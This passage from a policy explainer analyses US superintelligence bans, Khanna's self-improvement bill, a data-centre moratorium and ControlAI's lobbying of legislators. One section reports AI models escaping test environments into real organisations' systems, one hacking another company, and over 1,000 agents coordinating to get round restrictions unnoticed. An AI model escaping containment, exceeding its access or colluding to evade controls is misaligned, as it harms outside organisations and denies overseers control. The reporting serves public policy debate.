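| Whether to lift that ban | Congress, by passing a new law |
| Whether a particular system counts as superintelligence | The department at first, and a court if the developer disputes it |
| When the pause ends | The department, once it has staff and rules |
| Whether a company may build or sell advanced AI | The department, by granting a charter |
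| Whether a finished model may go to the public | The department, by final approval |

Congress keeps control of the first two decisions only if the Secretary cannot change the definitions. If the Secretary could change the compute threshold, the department could raise it to exempt most companies from the charter system, or lower it to cover efficient models trained with less computation. Letting the Secretary narrow the definition of superintelligence would be more serious, because that could lift part of a permanent ban without a vote in Congress.

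Even without such a power, officials would have to interpret the definition whenever they enforced it. But judges would make the final decision about what "most domains or tasks" means, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute.

### Prison and the corporate death penalty

A person who violated or tried to evade the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office compares this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

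Dissolving a company is a much stronger deterrent than the fines in the other bills. A penalty of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, which a leading AI company might pay to be first. But a prosecutor might hesitate to dissolve a company that runs services for hospitals and banks, because that would hurt its customers. American companies also normally get their corporate charters from a state, so the bill would need to explain how a federal court would dissolve one. Cancelling the department's AI charter would be simpler, since the company could survive and do other work.

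Enforcement would depend on the executive branch. Congress can make developing superintelligence a crime, but federal prosecutors, who work for the President, choose which cases to bring. As reported, the bill gives legislators no way to start a case against a developer if an administration declines to prosecute.

### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

Khanna's bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable, then uses its new abilities to improve itself again. The worry is that this cycle could move faster than people can check it. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" if the process had no constraints.

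At the end of September the bill was still a plan. Khanna had given CNBC a summary, and Stan (2026) described the main provisions in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*. The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency had approved the activity.

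Both conditions have to be met, so even after general safety rules were written, a company would still need the agency to approve its work. Nobody could get that approval at first, because the agency and its rules do not exist yet. Congress would set up the system but take no part in later approvals. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, no official could ever approve superintelligence. Khanna's reported provisions contain no separate ban on superintelligence, so a company that built one by ordinary training could apply to the agency for a licence.

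The new agency would license both the training and the deployment of models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A training licence is a clearer check than the Sanders–Casar plan because the company must obtain it before training starts. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency, whereas under the FRONTIER Act an assessor visits as a contractor paid by the developer. The agency would also regulate advanced chips and set standards for the isolated computers on which companies test models.

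Khanna would direct several criminal penalties at individual employees. Staff who disabled safeguards, kill switches or activity logs could face prosecution, as could anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. The word "knowingly" protects an engineer who had good reason to think a licence was in place. Deploying a model that destroyed civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. Companies would also need extensive liability insurance before any release, so insurers could in effect block a licensed model by refusing cover.

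Khanna told CNBC that he wanted "to give voice to the AI safety community". He based the bill on talks with nonprofit groups, including Model Evaluation and Threat Research, which measures what AI systems can do, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

The hardest drafting problem will be defining self-improvement. AI companies already use models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models, with people directing the work. If that counts, the ban would immediately stop normal practice at every leading company. If only a fully automatic cycle counts, a company might comply by having an employee approve each step without really examining it. The text could address this by requiring a person to review specified decisions, such as a change to the training method, with enough time and information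 to refuse.

### The case the sponsors make

Sanders and Casar rely heavily on recent accidents. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face also reached four other services. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models got from external test environments into real organisations' systems, and Meta disclosed one in which a model hacked another company after a mistake in a test's settings. According to the press release from Sanders's office, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

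None of these systems was superintelligent by the bill's later definition, so the accidents support the bill's middle layer better than the ban. They show that companies have trouble containing their current models, which is a reason for outside rules before they train stronger ones. The department's power to monitor systems at all stages would also cover test environments.

The sponsors also point to the companies' own promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling its models if they outpaced its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI later made comparable statements about halting development. Each company decides for itself when to stop, and it loses money and ground to its rivals if it does. A legal pause takes that decision away from all of them at the same time. Some employees of these companies seem to want this. ABC News quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at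 OpenAI, as saying of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games."

### Medicine and the cost of waiting

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, issued a statement within hours of the September announcement. Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He expected more capable systems to speed up medical discovery and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families, and thought it made no sense to give up those benefits when politicians were worried about affordability.

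Casar told reporters that he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs and that many systems would be unaffected. The second claim is convincing for specialised scientific models, because programs that predict the shapes of proteins have generally needed far less than 10²⁵ operations. It is less convincing for general-purpose models, which researchers increasingly use to plan experiments, read the literature and write software. The pause would stop companies from making better ones. A one-year pause might cause only a modest loss compared with the ordinary delays of drug development, but during a five-year pause patients could die of diseases that a better model would have helped to treat.

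The bill bans superintelligence permanently and makes no exception for a system that its developer could prove safe, even though a superintelligent system that people could control might be worth more than every current model combined. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press that a ban would be positive "for the foreseeable future", which is a narrower claim than saying it should be permanent. The sponsors could reply that a future Congress can repeal the ban if the evidence changes, and that elected members ought to make such a decision in public.

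### The race with China

President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that America was leading China "by a lot". On this view, a US ban would give an advantage to a rival without one. According to Casar, some people in the technology industry made the related objection that a mandatory American pause should wait for an international agreement.

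Casar answered that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". This is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't address the complaint about acting alone. The bill addresses that complaint more directly, as it would require the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence. The sponsors also want to use export controls to slow development elsewhere. Casar has cited Cold War agreements as a precedent, and Sanders urged Trump to raise the subject with President Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week.

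Those measures would take time, but the pause would start immediately. If talks failed, American companies would remain under the ban while Chinese companies carried on. Drafters could make the pause depend on an agreement, but foreign governments would then have a say in when an American law took effect. Trump has also rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, so his administration would be unlikely to negotiate such an agreement.

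The objection is weaker if Trump is right that America has a large lead, because a short pause would then be less risky. It also assumes that the country that wins can control what it builds. A ban would give up an enormous military and economic benefit if people can control superintelligence, but nothing worth having if they can't, since the country that built it first would then have no advantage over the second. People who agree about China can therefore disagree about the bill because they disagree about control. This argument gives less support to the 10²⁵ pause, which would also hold back useful models that fall far short of superintelligence.

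### Definitions that a defendant must understand

American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and judges tend to scrutinize a law more closely when it carries a possible 20-year prison sentence. The ban is unusually vulnerable to this challenge because the defining feature of what it forbids companies to develop may be measurable only after development, so an engineer could begin a training run in good faith and learn from the first tests that the result was illegal.

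The bill's compute threshold lets a developer know in advance when the pause and the charter system apply, and a review of the company's plan would let both sides discuss the risk before training. The precursor list gives people something to look for during development. An intent requirement, like the word "knowingly" in Khanna's summary, would protect an engineer who was surprised by a model's abilities, provided the company stopped and reported them.

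More specific rules are also easier to avoid. The federal assault weapons ban, in force from 1994 to 2004, identified some guns by name and others by features such as a bayonet mount, and manufacturers soon sold similar guns without the listed features. If the department published an exact test for superintelligence, a developer could train a model to score just under the limit. A secret test would leave honest companies unsure whether their models were banned. As a compromise, the department could publish the kinds of ability it tests for and keep the questions private, but officials would then decide much of what Congress's ban covers.

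On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in their own language, but the order left existing legal definitions unchanged, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. A court would still apply the definition in the bill. Voters and members of Congress might be more easily confused, since someone who hears of a superintelligence ban could now reasonably think it covers every chatbot.

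### A new department or a slower start

The Trump administration opposes both the ban and a dedicated regulator. On 1 and 2 September, just before the sponsors' announcement, all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles. According to Forkast, the principles advise governments to apply existing sector rules and avoid creating new bodies for AI. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, said that policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-a-kind policy problem". Sector rules are a poor fit for general-purpose models, as Senator Hirono's doubts in 2023 suggested. Casar complained that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

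Criticism has also come from people who share the sponsors' fears. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". He had earlier called for an enforceable agreement between Trump and Xi. Sanders left little room for such an approach at the unveiling, where he said that the driver of a car racing towards a cliff has to brake.

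A milder bill could keep the ban and the department but let companies continue work under temporary safety rules while officials wrote permanent ones. A slow start would then do less harm, but companies would lose their main reason to help set up the department. Members who preferred the full pause could set a deadline for the department's first rules and state what happens if the department misses it. They would have to choose between letting the pause lapse, which would reward a President who never staffs the department, and requiring Congress to vote on an extension.

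## The US data-centre moratorium that only a new law could end

Sanders's other AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, would require companies to stop building and upgrading AI data centres on the day it became law. They could resume only after Congress and the President enacted another law. Sanders introduced the bill as S. 4214 on 25 March 2026, six months before he unveiled the superintelligence ban. LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) lists him as its only Senate sponsor. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June with nine cosponsors.

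### Which sites would have to stop

Section 3 of the U.S. Senate text covers "the construction or upgrading of new or existing artificial intelligence data centers", which "may not commence or proceed". The word "proceed" extends the ban to half-built sites, with no exception for companies that already have their permits. The bill does not define "upgrading", which probably includes replacing 10,000 old chips with faster ones but not repairs such as swapping a failed chip for an identical one. It might also include installing a cooling system that saves water, although the bill's environmental supporters would presumably welcome that.

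A site qualifies as an AI data centre if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also qualifies if it has a capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts and either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. Dense power and liquid cooling are typical of AI hardware, so an inspector could apply the second test from the building plans without knowing what software the site would run.

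The 16,000 chips in the earlier training example would draw about 22 megawatts, just over the threshold, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server and the cooling. Many new sites are much larger. Daly (2026) reports in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* that a typical AI-focused centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, about six times the threshold.

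The 20-megawatt minimum applies only to the second test. A 10-megawatt site that trained models all day could qualify under the first. A 25-megawatt, liquid-cooled supercomputer would qualify under the second even if it were used only to forecast the weather. The definition also treats adjacent or connected buildings under common control as one site, so a company could not get below the minimum by splitting a 30-megawatt campus into two 15-megawatt halls.

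The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. But the bill sets no fine or prison term, so if a developer kept building, the government would probably have to ask a court to order it to stop.

### What the later law would have to contain

The moratorium lasts until one or more new laws "ensure" that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
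- workers benefit from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth with the public;
- future data centres do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only if the affected communities can approve or reject them.

One of those laws must also expressly terminate the moratorium.

"Ensure" is a high standard for a statute to meet. Congress can forbid a utility to charge households for a data centre's power lines, but it cannot guarantee that no site ever raises anyone's bill. The bill names no one to certify that the conditions have been met. In practice Congress would decide that itself by including the termination clause, because if it expressly ended the moratorium, a court would be very unlikely to revive it on the ground that Congress's jobs policy was too weak.

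Much of the press coverage relied on the sponsors' *Section by Section* summary, which differs from the bill. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quoted two sentences from the summary as "the legislative text".

| | Sponsors' summary | Bill text |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Building or upgrading "all new AI data center projects" | Building or upgrading new or existing centres |
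| What ends it | Congress "passes" legislation | Laws "are enacted", which normally takes the President's signature |
| List of conditions | Open ("not limited to") | Closed |
| Hardware under the export ban | US-origin advanced AI chips and computing hardware | Any semiconductors, computers or network equipment meant for large-scale AI |

### Who would approve AI products

Congress would decide when construction could resume, but it would not vote on individual AI products. The bill assigns those approvals to "the Federal Government" and leaves Congress to choose an agency, a deadline and a default in the later law. "Safe and effective" is the standard for new drugs in American law. Drug trials measure effectiveness against a particular disease, but a general-purpose model has no single task, so the later law would need a more precise test. The condition applies only before products are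 "released", so Congress could satisfy it without requiring approval for models that companies keep for internal use.

The Sanders–Casar bill would create a department to give final approval to the most advanced models. But it would not end the moratorium, because its reported provisions do not cover the wealth-sharing or electricity conditions and do not include a termination clause. If Congress passed both bills, the new department could grant charters while data-centre construction remained halted.

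### Training in existing centres

S. 4214 restricts data-centre construction but not the training of models. A company with 100,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example, running at half their peak speed, could train about 15 models a year with 10²⁶ operations each without building anything new. It could also move chips from serving customers to training, or find methods that need less computation.

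The moratorium would therefore slow the growth of AI rather than stop it, and the effect would increase over time as companies went without the new chips and sites they had planned. It would also favour companies that already own large data centres, because newcomers would have to rent from them, probably at rising prices. The bill gives nobody the power to halt a dangerous training run in an existing data centre, so a legislator worried about the next model rather than the models of 2029 would need a different law.

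### The export rule

Section 4 is meant to prevent companies from responding to a domestic ban by building abroad. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for other large-scale AI work, to any country without laws "comparable" to those listed in section 3. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the aim is to stop a global race to eliminate jobs or to build an AI "that destroys the planet".

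Probably no country has the full set of laws. The European Union regulates frontier models but does not require prior approval, and few governments have promised to share AI companies' wealth with the public. Read strictly, the rule would cut off American allies as well as rivals, though it would affect China less because China makes its own AI chips.

Under the export rule, the Secretary would have discretion to decide which foreign laws are comparable. The rule has no end date, and the termination clause in section 3 refers only to the moratorium. If Congress allowed construction to resume without meeting the bill's conditions, the United States could be refusing chips to other countries because they lack laws that Congress has not passed either.

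The rule divided people who favour controls on chips. In an exchange published by Asterisk, a critic asked why America should use its lead to export "a bundle of American labor and environmental priorities" rather than treat chip controls as a safety tool. A respondent pointed out that the sponsors also want foreign laws against existential risks from AI. The bill requires both kinds of law, so a country with excellent safety rules and weak unions might still not qualify.

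### Whether Congress can demand an express repeal

A later Congress can repeal any statute, so it could end the moratorium without meeting any of its conditions. It is less clear what would happen if a later law conflicted with the moratorium without mentioning it.

Congress has long written clauses that require later laws to use particular words. Under an 1871 statute, people who broke a criminal law before Congress repealed it still face the old penalty unless the repealing Act "shall so expressly provide". The U.S. Supreme Court considered that clause in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012).

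In 2010 Congress reduced the minimum sentences for crack cocaine offences without stating whether the change applied to people who had already offended but had not yet been sentenced. One of them, Corey Hill, had sold 53 grams in 2007. His judge sentenced him to ten years, the old minimum, and said he would have given him five if he had thought the new Act applied.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that it did apply. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that statutes enacted by one Congress "cannot bind a later Congress", which can repeal or modify them, or exempt a new law from them, "either expressly or by implication as it chooses". The dissenting justices disagreed with the majority about what Congress had meant in 2010, but agreed that express-statement requirements of this kind "are ineffective".

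The 1871 clause still had some force, because Breyer required the later law to clearly indicate the change, by its "plain import" or "fair implication". Marquette University Law School describes the old rule as a default. The case concerned criminal sentences, but the principle applies to statutes generally, so a court would probably treat the termination clause in S. 4214 similarly.

Congress could end the moratorium with a spending act that included the sentence "This Act terminates the data-centre moratorium", even if the act contained nothing about jobs, bills or product approval. S. 4214 requires that sentence to appear in a law that meets its conditions, but the newer statute would prevail and construction could restart at once.

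If Congress met every condition but the drafter forgot the termination clause, nothing in the new law would contradict the moratorium, so it would probably continue until Congress corrected the mistake.

A harder case is a law that orders the Energy Department to build an AI data centre on a named federal site, and pays for it, without mentioning the moratorium. The department could not obey both laws, so a court would probably exempt that site and leave the ban in force elsewhere. A vague grant for "AI infrastructure" would probably not create an exemption, since the department could spend the money on something the moratorium allows.

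The list of conditions puts political pressure on members, because they would have to explain ignoring it, but it does not legally bind them.

### The case for leaving release to Congress

Sanders called for "serious public debate and democratic oversight", and his office said the bill would slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up". If only Congress can end the pause, its members have to take responsibility for ending it. A President could not end it through appointments and permissive rules, as one could under the Sanders–Casar bill. A company that wanted to build a data centre would have to persuade majorities in both houses, which is harder to do in private than persuading one Secretary.

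Still, the bill only partly protects against a quiet waiver. As with the superintelligence ban, an administration that disliked the law could decline to enforce it. For the developer, that would be almost as good as a waiver, but riskier, because the next administration might go to court. Fixed daily fines and a right for states or nearby residents to sue could strengthen the bill.

Members would also be less accountable if the termination clause were part of a spending bill, because they could say they had voted to keep the government open.

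### Deadlock and bargaining

The most obvious objection to the moratorium is that Congress might take many years to agree on product approval, wealth sharing and union labour, and every site would stay frozen in the meantime. In 2026 Congress could not enact even the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have required states only to consider making data centres pay for the electricity infrastructure they need. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in July (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*) and the House passed it in September (CBS News, 2026, *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*), but Senate Democrats then blocked it. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "toothless" (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*).

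Supporters can answer that deadlock already favours the companies, and that a moratorium would give the industry a reason to want legislation. Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has used the idea this way. He endorsed a moratorium in June 2026, then told Siegel in July that he would first seek "federal guardrails", with a moratorium as a real possibility if that failed.

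This leverage would produce safety legislation only while the moratorium's supporters had the votes to block a one-sentence repeal. The industry would not need to accept the conditions if it could get such a repeal, and builders, suppliers and towns expecting tax revenue would join it in asking for one.

Congress is also slow to respond to evidence. An agency could exempt a harmless site within weeks, but under the bill the owner of the weather supercomputer would need an Act of Congress. Sanders said that Congress was "way behind where it should be" in understanding AI. He meant this as a reason to pause, but the same members would have to write the rules that ended the pause. The bill's quarterly reports would help them only partly, because the Energy Department would report on water, power, noise, wages and subsidies at each site, but not on what the models trained there could do.

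The usual reply is that a fast agency helps whoever controls it. A bill could leave the final decision to Congress and still reduce the delay. For example, it could let the Energy Department permit repairs and guarantee a vote on ending the moratorium within a fixed number of days after a report that the conditions were met. S. 4214 has no such timetable, so party leaders could avoid a vote indefinitely.

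The breadth of the conditions makes agreement harder, since a senator might want federal approval of AI products but strongly oppose rules on union labour. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* described the conditions as "a progressive policy grab bag" and argued that a pause does not replace AI governance. But a broad list gives unions, environmental groups and people worried about AI a shared reason to support the bill, and legislators can settle for less when they write the later law.

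People worried about AI have reason to be wary of that settlement. The campaign letter in Food & Water Watch's *Congress* cites water, energy bills, the climate and disruption to communities as reasons for members to support the bill, and does not mention product approval. If the companies offered to pay for their own power and water, part of the coalition might accept and let construction resume. Negotiators could drop product approval first, although it is the condition that matters most for frontier AI.

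### Reactions in Congress and outside it

Daly reported in March that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected a moratorium. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a moratorium would wave a "surrender flag" to China. The bill's findings do little to answer this objection. They quote Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as favouring a slowdown, but only if others slow down too. The findings also quote a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which is a different policy from halting construction.

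Democratic leaders did not endorse the moratorium even after Pallone did. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, told reporters that a moratorium was "certainly not a position that I've articulated" (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*). Schumer said his party wanted data centres to pay their share but had not said "Don't build data centers".

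*AI relies on data centers* (2026), published by the libertarian magazine Reason, called the bill "heavy-handed". Some critics shared Sanders's fears about superintelligence. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warned that opponents would use the bill to portray all AI regulation as "left-wing populist environmentalism dressed up in safety language". It conceded that the bill might do some good even without passing, by making a pause easier to discuss. From the left, Marx (2026), in *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, accused Sanders of responding to the industry's "deceptive narratives" and thought Ocasio-Cortez was taking better advice.

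Support grew after the November midterms. On 17 November, Representatives Jim McGovern and Chellie Pingree stood outside the Capitol with two newly elected Democrats and called for a moratorium (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Pingree cited energy prices, pollution and the strain on the grid. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, remained firmly opposed (Patteson and Merino, *Daily on Energy*, 2026).

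Edwards reports that voters backed some form of restriction in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on data centres. Those votes are good evidence that people want limits on construction near them, but much weaker evidence that they want federal approval of AI products. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards that a similar bill was likely in the new Congress but that its prospects were unclear.

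## Campaigns that recruit legislators against superintelligence

ControlAI, a nonprofit campaign group, tries to build support for a ban on superintelligence by persuading legislators one at a time that it is a real danger. It began contacting British parliamentarians in late 2024 and now also works in Canada, the United States and Germany. More than 125 British lawmakers have signed its statement, but the statement includes no call for a ban or for any kind of prior approval.

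### From a cold email to an amendment

ControlAI's staff write to politicians they have never met, brief those who reply on the risk of human extinction, and ask them to sign a short statement. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly and to act in Parliament. In the *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026), the group's founder, Andrea Miotti, argues that preventing superintelligence would require sacrifices that politicians will not accept until they understand the danger. Once they do, Miotti expects governments to pass national bans and negotiate agreements modelled on those that limit nuclear weapons.

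ControlAI's *Our Campaign* reported 24 British supporters in March 2025. ControlAI (2025) announced that Lord Goldsmith became the 90th that November, and California Insider's *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* reported that the total passed 100 in December. By 5 May 2026 it had reached 125. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%, therefore supported the campaign. Scotland and Wales held elections two days after that count, so some of the 32 may have lost or given up their seats.

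In August, ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, still listed the British total as "over 125". At the earlier pace of almost eight a month, the group would have added more than 20 names by then, so either recruitment had slowed or nobody had updated the figure. The page also listed a total of more than 400 lawmakers briefed across all four countries.

The British signatures came from more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians briefed who did not already support the campaign, about 48.5% signed. This rate is high, but politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more sympathetic than those who don't. Pressure from voters produced far fewer signatures. British subscribers to the group's mailing list sent over 10,000 emails, which led to an estimated five to ten.

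Some signatories have gone further. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In one, as Parallel Parliament records, a peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and push for an international ban. The AI researcher Connor Leahy made almost the same three requests to a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca and the House of Commons of Canada. Another witness at that hearing, Gabriel Alfour, said he had helped found ControlAI.

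In March 2026, with the group's help, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a signatory, proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives, but it would not require developers to get permission for anything. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored the amendment, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reported that in September Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence.

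### A comparison with other British campaigns

The May figures come from a study that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective charity. They compared ControlAI with eight other campaigns that sought endorsements in Britain, choosing ones that varied in method, size and political setting. For each campaign, they recorded the number of supporters, the time taken, the staff involved and its initial advantages.

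A comparison of campaigns found that ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year with roughly three staff working on Parliament. Only two of the other campaigns recruited parliamentarians at a similar rate: the People's Pledge, which sought a referendum on European Union membership, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which sought a climate law. ControlAI also started without insiders, celebrity supporters or existing public concern, whereas every other campaign had at least one advantage of this kind.

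The last column below divides each yearly rate by the study's estimates of parliamentary staff:

| Campaign | Supporters | Period | Supporters a year | A year for each staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 17 to 29 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 22 to 45 |
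| The Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 6 to 12 |

The study concludes that ControlAI's briefings won more endorsements per staff member than Zero Hour's approach. It estimates that Zero Hour had "one to two" people working on Parliament, and the conclusion holds if there were two but not if there was one.

ControlAI's total also includes peers and members of devolved legislatures, while the People's Pledge counted only MPs. Counting MPs alone, ControlAI recruited about 35 a year, less than half the rate of the People's Pledge and about the same as Zero Hour, which recruited 192 MPs in five and a half years. This is still a strong result for ControlAI, because few MPs had heard of its subject, whereas Zero Hour began after Parliament had passed a climate law and adopted a net-zero emissions target.

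lgonza and the co-author warn that signatures are not the same as influence on policy. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to the 2016 referendum, but both had also built public support outside Parliament. Signatures can disappear, too. A Conservative environmental group had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election. Nor can the study tell how many of ControlAI's signatories would have reached the same view from news coverage. Since all eight of the other campaigns were well known and relatively successful, the comparison also gives no idea of how often a campaign with 125 names ends in a law.

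The study's authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI commented on a draft, and the study recommends giving ControlAI more money. The authors disclose all this. The figures are detailed enough for readers to redo the calculations, but ControlAI supplied many of the figures.

### What a British signatory has endorsed

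The British text, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, has three short paragraphs. The first reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called for reducing the risk of extinction to be a global priority. Signatories accept that these people gave the warning, but do not necessarily agree with it. The second paragraph praises specialised AI for science and medicine, then asserts that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third calls on the UK to keep its promise to introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

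A signatory has therefore endorsed a claim about danger and a law whose content is almost entirely unspecified. A licensing system would satisfy the third paragraph, but so would compulsory testing, a stop order or a duty to register with the government. The statement does not propose a ban, a compute threshold or a regulator, and it gives Parliament no role after the law has passed. A legislator counting likely votes for an approval requirement would need to ask British signatories whether they support one.

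The Labour Party promised in 2024 to regulate frontier models. According to Particle News' *More than 100 UK lawmakers urge binding controls on frontier AI*, no bill had followed when the campaign passed 100 supporters, and officials replied that existing rules already covered AI.

This general wording helps explain how the list can include both Viscount Camrose, a former Conservative minister for AI, and John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party. It also allows people who want Britain to build more AI to support the campaign. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who helps lead it, told Ahmed (2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*) that success for her would mean "serious and significant investment" in British AI, along with guardrails and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat.

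ControlAI itself wants a ban on superintelligence. Its home page opens by calling for one and then gives the number of British supporters, so a visitor could easily conclude that 125 lawmakers had endorsed a ban. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), ControlAI's founder urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". A better measure of British support for a ban is the September letter in favour of Sobel's bill. More than 70 MPs and peers signed it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

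ControlAI offers its draft legislation to parliamentarians separately, so signing the statement does not commit them to it. An earlier policy brief, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposed turning the government's AI Security Institute into a regulator that would issue three kinds of licence:

- a training licence, for models that need more than 10²⁵ operations;
- a compute licence, for data centres and cloud companies able to perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second;
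- an application licence, for developers who build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they do not make it significantly more capable.

A data centre with about 100 of the chips in the earlier training example would reach the limit for a compute licence. Running at full speed, it would take more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the compute licence would cover sites that could not train a frontier model alone in any practical time. The brief also proposes an outright ban on superintelligence and on AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. The ban on such systems would stop normal practice at the leading companies, as would Khanna's ban on self-improvement if read broadly.

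Under this plan, a new AI Security Board would define the thresholds and could order shutdowns. Parliament would create the regulator, but the brief does not give it a vote on any licence or on changes to the thresholds.

### The texts in Canada and Germany

Canadian supporters of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* have endorsed a much stronger measure, a ban by treaty. The Canadian version calls on their government to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. The phrase is familiar from nuclear arms control, where each side inspects the other. The text also calls for protecting Canadians from superintelligence developed "at home and abroad", but it proposes no measure other than the international regime and gives no conditions for lifting the ban.

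The statement defines superintelligence as systems able to compromise national security by themselves, escape human oversight and upend international stability. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* uses the same definition. The statement is easy to sign because few politicians would defend building such systems. As a legal test, the definition would be hard to apply before training, as would the one in the Sanders–Casar bill. But the bill would also ban a system that outperformed every human scientist and stayed under control, which this definition would not cover.

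More than 30 MPs and senators supported the Canadian launch, which came days before the government published its national AI strategy, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. One MP, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of all the MPs of his party, the Bloc Québécois, and the campaign page names only 12 other people, so his signature appears to account for more than half of the total. A party's collective support may matter more in a vote than individual signatures, but it does not show that each of its MPs has attended a briefing.

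ControlAI reports that it briefed more than 120 Canadian parliamentarians in just over nine months with one staff member in the country. In the United States, lgonza and their co-author report briefings for 18 members of Congress and for staff in more than 90 congressional offices.

The German campaign is at an early stage. An English version of its page, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, listed one supporter, Matthias David Mieves. It referred to protecting Germans from superintelligence but called on Canada to negotiate the treaty, evidently an error left over from adapting the Canadian text.

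### The Statement on Superintelligence

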